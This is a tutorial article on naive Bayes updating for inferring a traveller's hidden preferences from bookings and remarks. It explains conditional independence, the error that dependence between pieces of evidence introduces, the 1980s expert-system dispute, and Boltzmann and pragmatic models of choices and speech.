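# Combining different kinds of evidence by naive Bayes updating, and what happens when they are not independent

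## Beliefs about a hidden preference, and what conditional independence means

Naive Bayes updating is a rule for combining several pieces of evidence about something an observer cannot see. The observer works out how strongly each piece favours one hypothesis over another and multiplies those strengths together, as if the pieces were connected only by their common subject. Here, the unseen thing is what a person wants. People give evidence of this when they buy one thing instead of another, say what they like, correct a helper who gets it wrong, or rate what they received. Any person or program acting on their behalf, such as a travel agent or a flight-booking program, has to infer what they want from this evidence.

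The hidden preference, written θ (theta), is what the person wants. Researchers call it a reward function when it assigns a number to every outcome. Each kind of trace is an evidence channel, so actions are one channel and language is another. Naive Bayes updating is called "naive" because it assumes the channels are conditionally independent. This assumption is easy to violate. For example, a traveller who books a flight and then talks about the booking may not have supplied two separate pieces of evidence.

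### One traveller, one booking

Suppose a traveller cares most about price or most about comfort, and the observer has no idea which. The traveller books the cheapest flight on offer and says "the cheapest one". The observer does know how each sort of traveller tends to behave:

| | Cares most about price | Cares most about comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any evidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Books the cheapest flight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
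| Says "the cheapest one" | 0.6 | 0.15 |

The first row is the prior, the probabilities the observer gives to the possible preferences before considering the evidence. The numbers below it are likelihoods, each the probability of an observation if a given preference were the true one. The two likelihoods in a row are for separate groups of people, so they need not add up to one, and in the last row they don't.

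In a hypothetical group of 1,000 travellers, half care about price and half about comfort. Of the 500 who care about price, 400 book the cheapest flight, as do 100 of the 500 who care about comfort. So 400 of the 500 travellers who book the cheapest flight care about price. An observer who knows about a traveller's booking, but not yet about the remark, therefore raises the probability of "price" from 0.5 to 0.80. This updated probability is called the posterior.

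Odds make the same calculation shorter. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1:1 and 0.80 is odds of 4:1. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For the booking, that ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1.

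The posterior, 0.80, equals the likelihood of the booking for a price-minded traveller, 0.8, only by coincidence. If the observer had started out thinking comfort four times as probable as price, the same booking would have brought the odds only to 1:1, a posterior of 0.5. The two quantities can differ greatly. In the encyclopedia's mortality figures, 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8% of the people in that age group died.

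The remark also has a likelihood ratio of 4 (0.6 / 0.15), so an observer who heard it but never saw the booking would reach the same 4:1 odds.

Statisticians often work with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because multiplying the odds by a factor then becomes addition. I. J. Good called the logarithm of that factor the weight of evidence, so initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds. In *Weight of Evidence*, he finds the formula for the factor in a 1921 paper by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, and notes that Jeffreys was calling its logarithm "support" by 1936. Alan Turing used the factor in codebreaking at Bletchley Park in 1941, without mentioning Bayes' theorem. He measured its logarithm in bans, named after the town of Banbury, where the codebreakers' stationery came from. A tenth of a ban, the deciban, corresponds to a factor of about 5/4, which Good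 thought was about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive. The booking adds 6 decibans, which takes the observer from 0, or even odds, to 6.

### What a single channel leaves open

A long enough record of bookings would settle a question with only two possible answers, but real preferences are more complex, and bookings may not reveal every detail. Suppose two travellers both like low fares, but one would pay $50 for extra legroom and the other only $5. If legroom never costs between $5 and $50 on the flights they see, they will always book alike.

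Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far this problem goes for several kinds of data. They asked which reward functions would remain indistinguishable even with infinite data. Some of the answers are odd. A person who compares two courses of action and always picks the better one reveals only an ordering. A person who makes mistakes, and makes more of them when the two are close in value, reveals over many comparisons how far apart the values are, so the noisy data carry more information than the perfect data. (This depends heavily on the errors having exactly the form that the model assumes.)

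They also proved that if each of two sources can separate some pair of reward functions that the other cannot, the two together leave strictly less ambiguity than either leaves alone. This is the basic argument for watching and listening at once. However, in a fixed environment, most of the sources they studied have similar blind spots, and they suggest that data from several different environments could reduce the ambiguity. For the traveller, that would mean looking at other routes with other fares, and a second channel might be a poor substitute for this.

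The gaps in what each kind of feedback reveals are easier to see when data is limited. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) tested *MAVRL*, a method for learning one reward function from several kinds of feedback, on small simulated grids and mapped what each kind determined about the reward. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the demonstrator's path and left large regions undetermined. Comparisons between pairs of routes covered more of the grid but sometimes gave high value to squares that were only on the way to a good one. Ratings located the goal and little of what surrounded it. Stop signals, where a supervisor halts a bad run, identified the regions to avoid but gave little guidance about where to go. The estimate from all the feedback together came close to the true reward. Because the feedback was simulated, the experiment gives evidence about what each kind could contribute,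 but almost none about how the different kinds are related when they come from a real person.

### Plain independence and conditional independence

Two observations are independent in the ordinary sense when learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. The traveller's booking and remark are far from independent in this sense, even if only the underlying preference connects them. Of the 1,000 travellers, 500 booked the cheapest flight. Among these, 80% care about price, and 60% of those say "the cheapest one"; the other 20% care about comfort, and 15% of those say it. The overall share who say it is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.51. Among the 500 who booked another flight, 20% care about price and 80% about comfort, so the share is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.24. Travellers who booked the cheapest flight are thus about twice as likely to say "the cheapest one" as those who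 didn't.

This correlation is harmless. In fact it is what makes the channels useful, since a booking and a remark that both depend on the preference are bound to go together across a mixed crowd. The correlation that causes trouble is any that remains among travellers who share a preference. Conditional independence is the absence of that remainder: once the observer knows the preference, the booking is no further help in predicting the words. In symbols,

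P(words | action, θ) = P(words | θ).

The equation has to hold for every possible preference, here for the price-minded and for the comfort-minded separately. The University of Oxford's *Conditional Independence*, a chapter of lecture notes on statistics, lists several equivalent forms, of which the most useful here is

P(action, words | θ) = P(action | θ) × P(words | θ).

This version shows that the relation is symmetrical, so if the booking doesn't help predict the words, the words don't help predict the booking. According to the notes, the statistician A. P. Dawid made the first systematic study of the idea in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory* (1979), where he argued that a few of its simple properties provide a framework for much of statistical inference.

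An older name for the same relation comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who wrote that a common cause "screens off" its effects from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the example of a falling barometer, which is correlated with storms because a drop in air pressure causes both. Once someone knows that the pressure has dropped, seeing that a broken barometer has not moved leaves the probability of a storm unchanged. In Reichenbach's own example, the leading man of a touring theatre company falls seriously ill on 17% of nights, but on about 43% of the nights when the leading lady is ill, because the two eat at the same restaurants. On nights when the restaurant has served tainted food, he has an 80% chance of falling ill whether or not she is ill.

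The raw correlation between two pieces of evidence doesn't show whether they are conditionally independent. The 51% and 24% above show a strong correlation that disappears within each group. The Oxford notes give an example of the reverse, from 674 murder cases in Florida between 1976 and 1987. Overall, 11% of white defendants and 8% of black defendants were sentenced to death, which is close to no relation. Among cases with white victims, the figures were 11% of white defendants (53 out of 467) and 23% of black defendants (11 out of 48). Among cases with black victims, they were 0 out of 16 and 4 out of 143. The notes add that the gap is not statistically significant in so small a data set, but the arithmetic would be the same with ten times as many cases in the same proportions. An observer who finds bookings and remarks unrelated across all travellers therefore can't conclude that they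 are unrelated among travellers who want the same thing.

Whether conditional independence holds also depends on how finely the observer describes the preference. A common cause with many values may screen off its effects when one knows the exact value, but the encyclopedia warns against expecting the same after lumping values together. The label "cares most about price" covers both people who would accept a much worse flight to save a dollar and people who lean slightly towards the cheaper fare. Conditional independence could hold given the exact strength of the preference but fail given only the label.

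With more than two channels, each channel has to be independent of all the others taken together, given the preference. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, gives an example in which the central variable is whether something is human. Across the things one might meet in the world, speaking a language, wearing clothes and having ten digits are all evidence for one another, since rocks and apples have none of these traits. Among humans the link may vanish; for example, a man who lost a finger in an accident is no more likely than anyone else to be a nudist. Yudkowsky says that assuming conditional independence "usually isn't quite true" but simplifies the calculations enormously. Baur and colleagues assume without argument that their observations "are conditionally independent given the reward function".

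### Two diagrams

A dependence diagram shows which quantities directly influence which. Each quantity is a point, and an arrow runs from each influence to the quantity it influences. A point's parents are the points with arrows into it. The joint probability of all the quantities is the product of each quantity's probability given its parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* derives this rule from the assumption that the diagram leaves out no relevant influence.

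The simplest diagram for the traveller has one arrow from the preference, θ, to the action (the booking) and another from the preference to the words. The words have a single parent, the preference, so their probability is P(words | θ), which does not depend on the action. The other diagram adds an arrow from the action to the words, so the words have two parents and their probability is P(words | action, θ).

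Hitchcock (2010), in *Supplement to Probabilistic Causation*, gives a general rule for reading independence off such diagrams. Two quantities are independent, given what the observer knows, if every path between them is blocked. A known quantity in the middle of a path blocks it, unless the arrows on both sides point into that quantity. If they do, the path is blocked as long as the observer knows neither that quantity nor anything further down the arrows from it. In the first diagram, the only path from action to words runs up to the preference and down again. Both arrows point away from the preference, so knowing the preference blocks the path and screens off the booking from the remark. The extra arrow in the other diagram is a path from action to words with nothing in the middle, so knowing the preference cannot block it.

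The extra arrow is realistic for flights. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), pairs of people played a booking game in which one player had secret preferences and described the flight they wanted to the other. Some players described their tastes ("anything but american"), some only identified a flight on the list ("i like the flight that is $64"), and many did some of both. Someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may only be using the airline to identify the flight. The paper's diagram therefore has the preference influence the words both directly and through the flight the speaker has in mind. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the mixture. At α = 0 the words describe the preference and take no account of the flight, which is the diagram without the extra arrow, and at α = 1 they only identify the flight.

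The traveller's numbers fit both of these extremes. Suppose the words only name the flight, so three quarters of the people who book the cheapest flight say "the cheapest one", whatever they care about, and nobody says it about any other flight. Then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of the price-minded say it and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 of the comfort-minded do, which are the likelihoods in the first table.

| Share who say "the cheapest one" | After booking the cheapest | After booking another | Overall |
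|---|---|---|---|
| Words describe the preference: price | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Words describe the preference: comfort | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Words name the flight: price | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Words name the flight: comfort | 0.75 | 0 | 0.15 |

When the words only name the flight, an observer who has seen the booking learns nothing more about the preference from the remark, because both sorts of traveller are equally likely to make it once they have booked that flight. The odds stay at 4:1. The remark has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own only because it indicates the booking. Studying each channel separately, however carefully, can't distinguish the two cases, because it gives only the last column, which is the same for both.

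## How naive Bayes multiplies evidence

An observer who sees a booking (a, for action) and hears a remark (u, for utterance) needs to know how probable the two are together under each possible preference. The chain rule of probability gives the exact answer:

P(a, u | θ) = P(a | θ) × P(u | a, θ).

To find the share of price-minded travellers who book the cheapest flight and also say "the cheapest one", take the share who book it and multiply by the share of those bookers who say it. This holds for any two events and assumes nothing about them. Naive Bayes updating changes the last term. In place of P(u | a, θ), the probability of the remark among people who have this preference and made this booking, it puts P(u | θ), the probability of the remark among everyone who has the preference:

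P(a, u | θ) ≈ P(a | θ) × P(u | θ).

The rest is ordinary Bayes' theorem. Multiplying by the prior gives

P(θ | a, u) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(u | θ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer works out the right-hand side for every possible preference, then divides each result by the total so that the posteriors add up to one. For the traveller, the results are 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 for price and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.015 for comfort. Price therefore gets 0.24 / 0.255, or 0.94. The calculation in odds is shorter: start at 1:1, multiply by 4 for the booking and by 4 for the remark, and the result is 16:1.

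A longer record works the same way. In the exact chain rule, the probability of the tenth observation is conditional on the preference and the nine observations before it, but naive Bayes conditions it only on the preference.

The same substitution appears in the odds form. In *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (a 1980s paper that went online in 2013), Heckerman writes the exact likelihood ratio for two pieces of evidence as the ratio for the first times the ratio for the second given the first. The first piece can be left out of the second ratio if the two are independent under both the hypothesis and its negation. This is the familiar condition when there are only two possible preferences, because the negation of "price" is then "comfort", but it is a much stronger condition when there are three or more.

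### Adding log-odds, one observation at a time

In log-odds, the naive product is a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log [P(a | price) / P(a | comfort)] + log [P(u | price) / P(u | comfort)].

The remark adds 6 decibans, as the booking did, so the observer ends at 12 decibans, or odds of 16:1. The physicist E. T. Jaynes used the same scale but called the units decibels. In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of a probability textbook, he recommends the scale because intuition works badly for probabilities close to one. The difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 meant little to him, but after some practice he found the difference between 30 and 40 decibels meaningful.

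A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the observer can update on each observation as it arrives. The posterior after the booking, 4:1, becomes the prior for the remark, and the observer no longer needs to remember the booking. Someone who hears the remark before learning of the booking also ends at 16:1.

The result of exact updating doesn't depend on order either, but the size of each step does. If the remark only names the flight, it adds nothing after the booking. In the reverse order, the remark brings the odds to 4:1 and the booking adds nothing, because everyone who says "the cheapest one" has booked that flight. Under the naive rule, each observation has the same weight wherever it comes in the sequence. Jaynes calls this "independent additivity" in *Nonextensibility beyond the binary case*, a section of the finished textbook. Increments in log-odds always add up, but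 they are fixed in advance only if the probabilities are independent.

Heckerman asked which other measures of a change in belief could work like this. He required that the prior belief and a single number for the update determine the new belief, that logically equivalent inputs give equal updates, and that successive updates combine into one. These requirements alone imply that updates add up on some scale. If conditionally independent evidence must also have a fixed weight, the only measures left are the likelihood ratio and rescalings of it, such as its logarithm.

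Yudkowsky points out that a common kind of artificial neuron can do the same sum if its input weights match the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. Its S-shaped output curve then converts the total from log-odds to a probability. In natural logarithms, the booking and the remark contribute 1.39 each, and the curve converts their sum, 2.77, to a probability of 0.94.

### What the assumption buys

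The main advantage of naive Bayes is that the observer needs to know fewer probabilities. With n yes-or-no observations, a full table for one preference needs 2^n − 1 probabilities, one for each possible combination except the last, which can be worked out because they all add up to one. Naive Bayes needs only n, one per observation.

| Yes-or-no observations | Numbers in a full table, per preference | Numbers for naive Bayes, per preference |
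|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 30 |

A travel agency is unlikely to have a million past customers whose preferences it knows for certain, let alone enough to see every combination of 20 observations several times, so most of a table of those combinations would be empty. A few hundred customers would be enough to get tolerable estimates of the 20 separate probabilities.

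The assumption also lets different people build the models separately. One team can study how travellers choose flights and another how they talk about them, without data in which the same person does both. Adding ratings as a third channel doesn't change the existing models.

Missing data are easy to handle too. If the observer never learned whether the traveller said anything, the rule leaves out the factor for words. But if the observer learned that the traveller did not say "the cheapest one", that is evidence and needs its own factor. Its probability is 0.4 for a price-minded traveller and 0.85 for a comfort-minded one. The ratio is about 0.47, which lowers the odds after the booking from 4:1 to about 1.9:1.

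These savings mattered a great deal when computing was slow or manual. Turing's codebreakers scored their guesses by adding decibans. In 1961, Homer Warner and colleagues in Utah used a computer to diagnose congenital heart disease from patients' symptoms and signs, with a likelihood for each finding under each disease. That year, M. E. Maron used a similar calculation to assign abstracts of computing papers to subject categories by the words they contained. Text classification became the best-known use of the rule, above all in spam filters. A table of every combination of 10,000 words would be too large to store, but a filter can easily store 10,000 probabilities for spam and 10,000 for legitimate mail.

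### The dependence factor

The error that the naive rule makes has an exact formula. For any hypothesis H, divide the true joint probability by the naive product:

R(H) = P(a, u | H) / [P(a | H) × P(u | H)].

R is 1 if the observations are independent given H. It is above 1 if they occur together more often than the naive product predicts, and below 1 if they do so less often. The exact likelihood under H is the naive one multiplied by R(H), so the correct odds of price against comfort are the naive odds multiplied by

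dependence factor = R(price) / R(comfort).

Suppose again that the words only name the flight, so that three quarters of its bookers in each group make the remark.

| | Cares most about price | Cares most about comfort |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of booking and remark | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Naive product | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 |
| R | 1.25 | 5 |

The dependence factor is 1.25 / 5 = 1/4, which turns 16:1 into 4:1. In decibans, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6.

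The factor differs from 1 even though both groups are equally likely to name the flight they booked, because R compares how often people in a group make the remark after this booking with how often they make it in general. Price-minded travellers say "the cheapest one" 60% of the time in general and 75% of the time after this booking, a modest rise. Comfort-minded travellers say it only 15% of the time in general, so a rise to 75% makes it five times as likely. The naive product treats the remark as unlikely from a comfort-minded traveller, even after a booking that makes it likely.

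If R is the same under both hypotheses, it cancels, however large it is. Suppose the booking made the remark 1.25 times as likely in both groups, raising it from 0.6 to 0.75 for the price-minded and from 0.15 to 0.1875 for the comfort-minded. The likelihood ratio of the remark would still be 4 after the booking, so 16:1 would be exactly right.

*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, also from the 1980s and posted in 2013) shows with an example that the factor can depend on what the observer sees. One urn contains one white ball and two black balls, and another contains two white and one black. Someone picks an urn at random and draws two balls without putting the first one back, so the draws are dependent whichever urn it is.

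If the person draws white and then black, the true probability of those draws is 1/3 for either urn, and the naive product is 2/9. The ratio of the two, R, is 1.5 for both urns and cancels, so the naive answer of even odds is correct. If both balls are black, the naive rule gives odds of 4:1 for the urn with two black balls. The balls must in fact have come from that urn, because the other has only one black ball.

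Something similar can happen with the traveller who books the cheapest flight but doesn't say "the cheapest one". The naive odds for this traveller were about 1.9:1. If the words only name the flight, a quarter of those who book it in each group leave them out, so their absence is uninformative and the odds should stay at 4:1. The dependence factor is now about 2.1, and the naive odds are too low.

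To compute the factor, the observer needs P(u | a, θ), which the naive rule avoids. For one booking and one remark, this requires only one extra number per preference, the share of bookers with that preference who make the remark. For 20 observations, the observer would again have to fill in the million-cell table, unless the observer can assume something about which observations affect which.

### Three or more preferences

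The traveller examples so far have treated "not price" as meaning "comfort". We now add a third type of traveller, who cares most about arriving early in the day, and assume that the three preferences are equally probable at first. The observer sees the traveller take a 6 a.m. flight and, on a separate occasion, hears the traveller say that dawn starts are fine. We assume these observations are independent given each preference.

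| | Price | Early arrival | Comfort | Not price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 6 a.m. flight | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Says dawn starts are fine | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

The last column is the average of the early-arrival and comfort columns. If the two observations were also independent given "not price", the bottom entry would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It is 0.41, because this group mixes people who usually do both things with people who hardly ever do either. Within the group, someone who took the 6 a.m. flight probably cares about arriving early, and so has an 82% chance of approving of dawn starts, compared with 50% for the group as a whole. In general, observations that are independent under each of several hypotheses need not be independent when those hypotheses are grouped together.

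An observer who scores each preference against its own negation gets this wrong. Each observation has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for price against "not price", so multiplying the ratios leaves the probability of price at one third. The correct method multiplies the likelihoods under each preference separately, which gives 0.25 : 0.81 : 0.01, or posteriors of 0.23 for price, 0.76 for early arrival and 0.01 for comfort. Together, the two observations are evidence against price, although each alone is irrelevant to it.

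Heckerman and Horvitz give an extreme version with three urns, one half black and half white, one all white and one all black. This time the person puts each ball back after drawing it. A black ball on the first draw doesn't change the probability that the person is drawing from the mixed urn. A black ball after a white one proves that they are.

The error can also start small and grow. A set of worked solutions to the exercises in Jaynes's book, also titled *Elementary hypothesis testing*, considers a box of parts from one of three machines. Machine A makes a third of its parts defective (prior 1/11), machine B makes a sixth defective (prior 10/11), and machine C makes 99% defective (prior one in a million). If the box did not come from machine C, the first part has a probability of 2/11, or about 0.182, of being defective. Finding a defective part makes machine A more likely, so the probability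 for the next part rises to 7/36, or about 0.194. Ignoring this rise overstates the evidence from the second part by only 7%. But after ten defective parts in a row, the correct probability that the box came from machine C is 0.37, while using 2/11 for every part gives 0.96.

The parts in this example don't affect each other, which may be why the mistake is tempting. Jaynes blamed it on confusing causal independence, where neither event influences the other, with logical independence, where learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. The apple crop doesn't influence the peach crop, but news of a bad year for apples can still change the probability of a bad year for peaches.

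### The dispute over expert systems

Researchers argued about this problem in the 1980s because of expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by specialists. One of these, PROSPECTOR, assessed sites for mineral exploration using an updating method that Duda, Hart and Nilsson had published in 1976. The method multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. It assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both given the hypothesis and given its negation. These two assumptions are consistent when the only possibilities considered are a single hypothesis and its negation.

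In *On the Independence Assumption Underlying Subjective Bayesian Updating* (1981), Pednault, Zucker and Muresan claimed to prove that if the same assumptions hold for each of three or more hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, then no evidence can change the probability of any of them.

Glymour (1985), in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*, showed with a counterexample that the theorem is false. The counterexample has three equally probable hypotheses and two pieces of evidence. The first piece, like a coin flip, has probability 1/2 under every hypothesis, and the second is certain under one hypothesis and impossible under the other two. All the independence assumptions hold, yet observing the second piece makes one hypothesis certain. Glymour traced the mistake to an algebraic error in a 1972 paper by Hussain, on which the 1981 proof relied. He left open whether the theorem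 holds when the evidence never reduces any hypothesis to probability zero.

In *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (1985), Johnson showed that it would still be false. Johnson kept the coin flip and set the clue's probability to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 under the three hypotheses. The clue then changes the probabilities of the hypotheses from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, without ruling any out.

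In this example the coin flip is still useless, and Johnson proved that this is no accident. With three or more hypotheses, the assumptions allow at most one piece of evidence to change the probability of any given hypothesis. The proof begins by writing out both independence assumptions for a hypothesis H and two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2. Adding up the resulting equations over all n hypotheses leaves

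(n − 2) × P(E1) × P(E2) = (n − 2) × P(E1 and E2).

With two hypotheses, both sides are zero and the equation imposes no restriction. With three or more, dividing by n − 2 shows that E1 and E2 must be independent in the plain sense, before anyone knows which hypothesis is true. Substituting this back into the equation for H gives

[P(E1) − P(E1 | H)] × [P(E2) − P(E2 | H)] = 0.

One of the brackets must therefore be zero, so at least one of the two pieces of evidence has no bearing on H.

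The assumptions are unreasonable because they require plain independence, which rules out the harmless correlation between a booking and a remark that both reveal a preference.

Different pieces of evidence can still change the probabilities of different hypotheses. Johnson gives an example with four equally probable hypotheses. E1 has probability 1/3 under H1, 2/3 under H2 and 1/2 under H3 and H4. E2 has probability 1/2 under H1 and H2, 1/3 under H3 and 2/3 under H4. Only E1 can change the probabilities of H1 and H2, and only E2 can change those of H3 and H4. The 1981 claim was therefore too strong, but a program that can use only one piece of evidence per hypothesis is still very limited.

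To fix this, Johnson kept independence given each hypothesis but dropped independence given its negation. Glymour mentions that Pearl and Kim had already argued that this was more realistic. Johnson justified it with an example of two instruments that measure the same quantity with unrelated errors. Their readings are independent given the exact value, but still strongly correlated given only that the value is not 20, because both depend on the true value. Likewise, learning that a traveller's limit for extra legroom isn't $20 leaves every other limit open, and both bookings and remarks will continue to vary with the true limit.

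The problem also affected programs that used other measures of evidence. MYCIN, a medical expert system from Stanford, gave each rule a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1 for how far its evidence should change belief in a hypothesis. Heckerman and Horvitz argued that a rule can have a fixed strength, whatever else the program knows, only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Programmers liked such systems because they could add or delete a rule without changing the others. With three or more competing hypotheses, the program would still run after such a change, but the remaining rules might have the wrong strengths.

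An observer can still use naive Bayes with any number of preferences. Jaynes notes that one can always compare just two hypotheses, and that fixed, additive weights work within that pair. If two hypotheses are 22.3 and 31.9 decibels ahead of a third, they are 9.6 decibels apart. For the traveller who doesn't mind dawn starts, early arrival is about 5 decibans ahead of price and comfort is 14 behind it. To find the probability of "not price", the observer should multiply the likelihoods for each of the other preferences, then add the results.

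## Turning actions and words into likelihoods

An observer could estimate likelihoods by counting past customers, but only if the observer already knew what they wanted. Researchers therefore usually model how a person with a given preference would behave, and use the model to calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under each preference.

### Actions as noisy choices

The standard model for actions is Boltzmann-rational choice. A person usually picks the best option, sometimes picks another, and rarely picks one that is much worse. If r(c) is the reward of option c to this person, and C is the set of options, then

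P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the person picks at random, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula for someone who settles for "good enough", so that the average reward of their choices falls short of the best by a fixed margin. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the Boltzmann pattern is the one with the highest entropy, meaning that it builds in the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin gives a lower β.

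Suppose the traveller can choose among three flights, with these rewards:

| | Cheap, cramped, morning | Roomy, morning | Roomy, evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares most about price | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cares most about comfort | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

At β = 1, a price-minded traveller books the cheap flight with probability exp(2.1) / (exp(2.1) + 1 + 1) = 8.17 / 10.17, or 0.80. A comfort-minded traveller books it with probability 1 / (1 + 2.01 + 2.01), or 0.20. These are the likelihoods used earlier, with a ratio of 4. At β = 2, which describes a traveller who chooses more carefully, they become 0.97 and 0.11. The ratio rises to 8.8, so the same booking is stronger evidence that the traveller is price-minded.

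The formula contains β and the reward only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This means we can't tell from choices alone whether a person is careless with strong tastes or careful with weak ones. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by estimating language models' preferences together with behavioural parameters, which include precision, a bias towards repetition, and occasional lapses. Averaging over these parameters at the end gives a posterior for the preferences that allows for uncertainty about the behaviour.

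People seem to reason about each other in a similar way. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked participants to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, X. The strongest evidence was choosing X alone over four other single items. Choosing X together with three other items over a single item was weak evidence. The formula explains the difference, because almost anyone would take four items over one, whichever items they liked. Predictions from a model of this kind agreed with the rankings, and another experiment in the paper found that participants did not expect choosers to be perfect maximisers.

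### Options the person never considered

The sweets example shows that the strength of the evidence depends on what the person turned down, which the observer often has to guess. Suppose the traveller books the roomy morning flight on a website that doesn't list the cheap one. An observer who assumes that the traveller saw all three flights will use a likelihood of 0.10 for price and 0.40 for comfort, and arrive at odds of 4:1 for comfort. But the traveller saw only the two roomy flights, and either sort of traveller would book the morning one half the time, so the booking is no evidence of which sort this traveller is.

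In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one the shopper notices. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and getting fewer peanuts.

They also simulated such mistakes on small grids, where a robot had to learn from demonstrations how much a person minded crossing lava. In the median case, the mistake made no difference to the quality of the robot's route. The results were worst when the robot wrongly assumed the person had the best option and didn't know about other options the person did have. The robot could then interpret the person's choice as the worst one possible and conclude the opposite of the truth.

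The direction of the error is hard to predict. In these simulations, a robot that assumed too many options tended to be underconfident, but in the flight example the same mistake can make an observer overconfident. If one of the roomy flights had sold out before the traveller looked, booking the cheap one would justify odds of only 2.7:1, while an observer who assumed three options would arrive at 4:1.

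Freedman and colleagues proved that the errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set of options, and if each set is equally likely to be the real one. The second condition seems unlikely to hold for an observer looking at a full list of flights, because they will more often assume too many options than too few.

### Literal and pragmatic readings of words

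A sentence has no reward of its own, so a model of words has to connect sentences to outcomes. The simplest way is to assume a literal listener, who treats every outcome consistent with the sentence as equally likely. For this listener, "a morning flight" rules out the evening flight and leaves the two morning flights equally likely.

A pragmatic listener also considers what else the speaker could have said. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard model, the Rational Speech Acts framework. It starts from the literal listener and adds a speaker who wants to convey an outcome w and picks sentence u with probability proportional to exp(β × U(u, w)). The usefulness, U, is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to w after hearing u. The pragmatic listener then uses this speaker's probabilities as the likelihoods in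 Bayes' theorem. Someone who ate all the cookies could truthfully say "I ate some of the cookies", but would probably have said "all", so the pragmatic listener who hears "some" infers that some are left.

Suppose the traveller can say only "the cheapest one", "a morning flight" or "the evening flight", and β is 1. A traveller who wants the cheap flight can truthfully say either of the first two. A literal listener would pick the right flight with probability 1 after hearing "the cheapest one" and with probability 1/2 after hearing "a morning flight". This traveller therefore says "a morning flight" with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 1/3. A traveller who wants the roomy morning flight always says "a morning flight", because the other two phrases would be false.

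The next table combines this with the share of travellers who want each flight, calculated from the Boltzmann formula at β = 1. The literal column adds up the shares of travellers for whom "a morning flight" is true. The pragmatic column does the same, but counts only a third of those who want the cheap flight.

| | Wants cheap morning | Wants roomy morning | Wants roomy evening | Literal likelihood | Pragmatic likelihood |
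|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Comfort | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

The literal listener moves from even odds to 1.5:1 for price, and the pragmatic listener to about 1.3:1 for comfort. The pragmatic listener favours comfort because a price-minded traveller would probably have said "the cheapest one". This inference depends on which sentences the traveller could have used, just as the inference from a booking depends on which flights were available. If the website had hidden the fares, the traveller couldn't have known which flight was cheapest, and the literal likelihoods would be correct.

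The pragmatic listener also has to guess what the speaker is trying to achieve. Sumers and colleagues replaced the speaker who wants to convey a fact with one who wants the listener to choose well. The number of future decisions this speaker considers is called the horizon. In their mushroom-picking example, the speaker can give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or a description ("blue ones are bad"). In simulations, instructions worked better when the listener had one decision to make, and descriptions worked better when there were many.

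In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a pragmatic listener who assumed a longer horizon than the speaker intended overgeneralised and did worse than a literal listener. A travel agent might make this mistake by taking "the 6 a.m. one" as advice for every future trip. A pragmatic listener who inferred the horizon along with the reward avoided the problem but drew more cautious conclusions.

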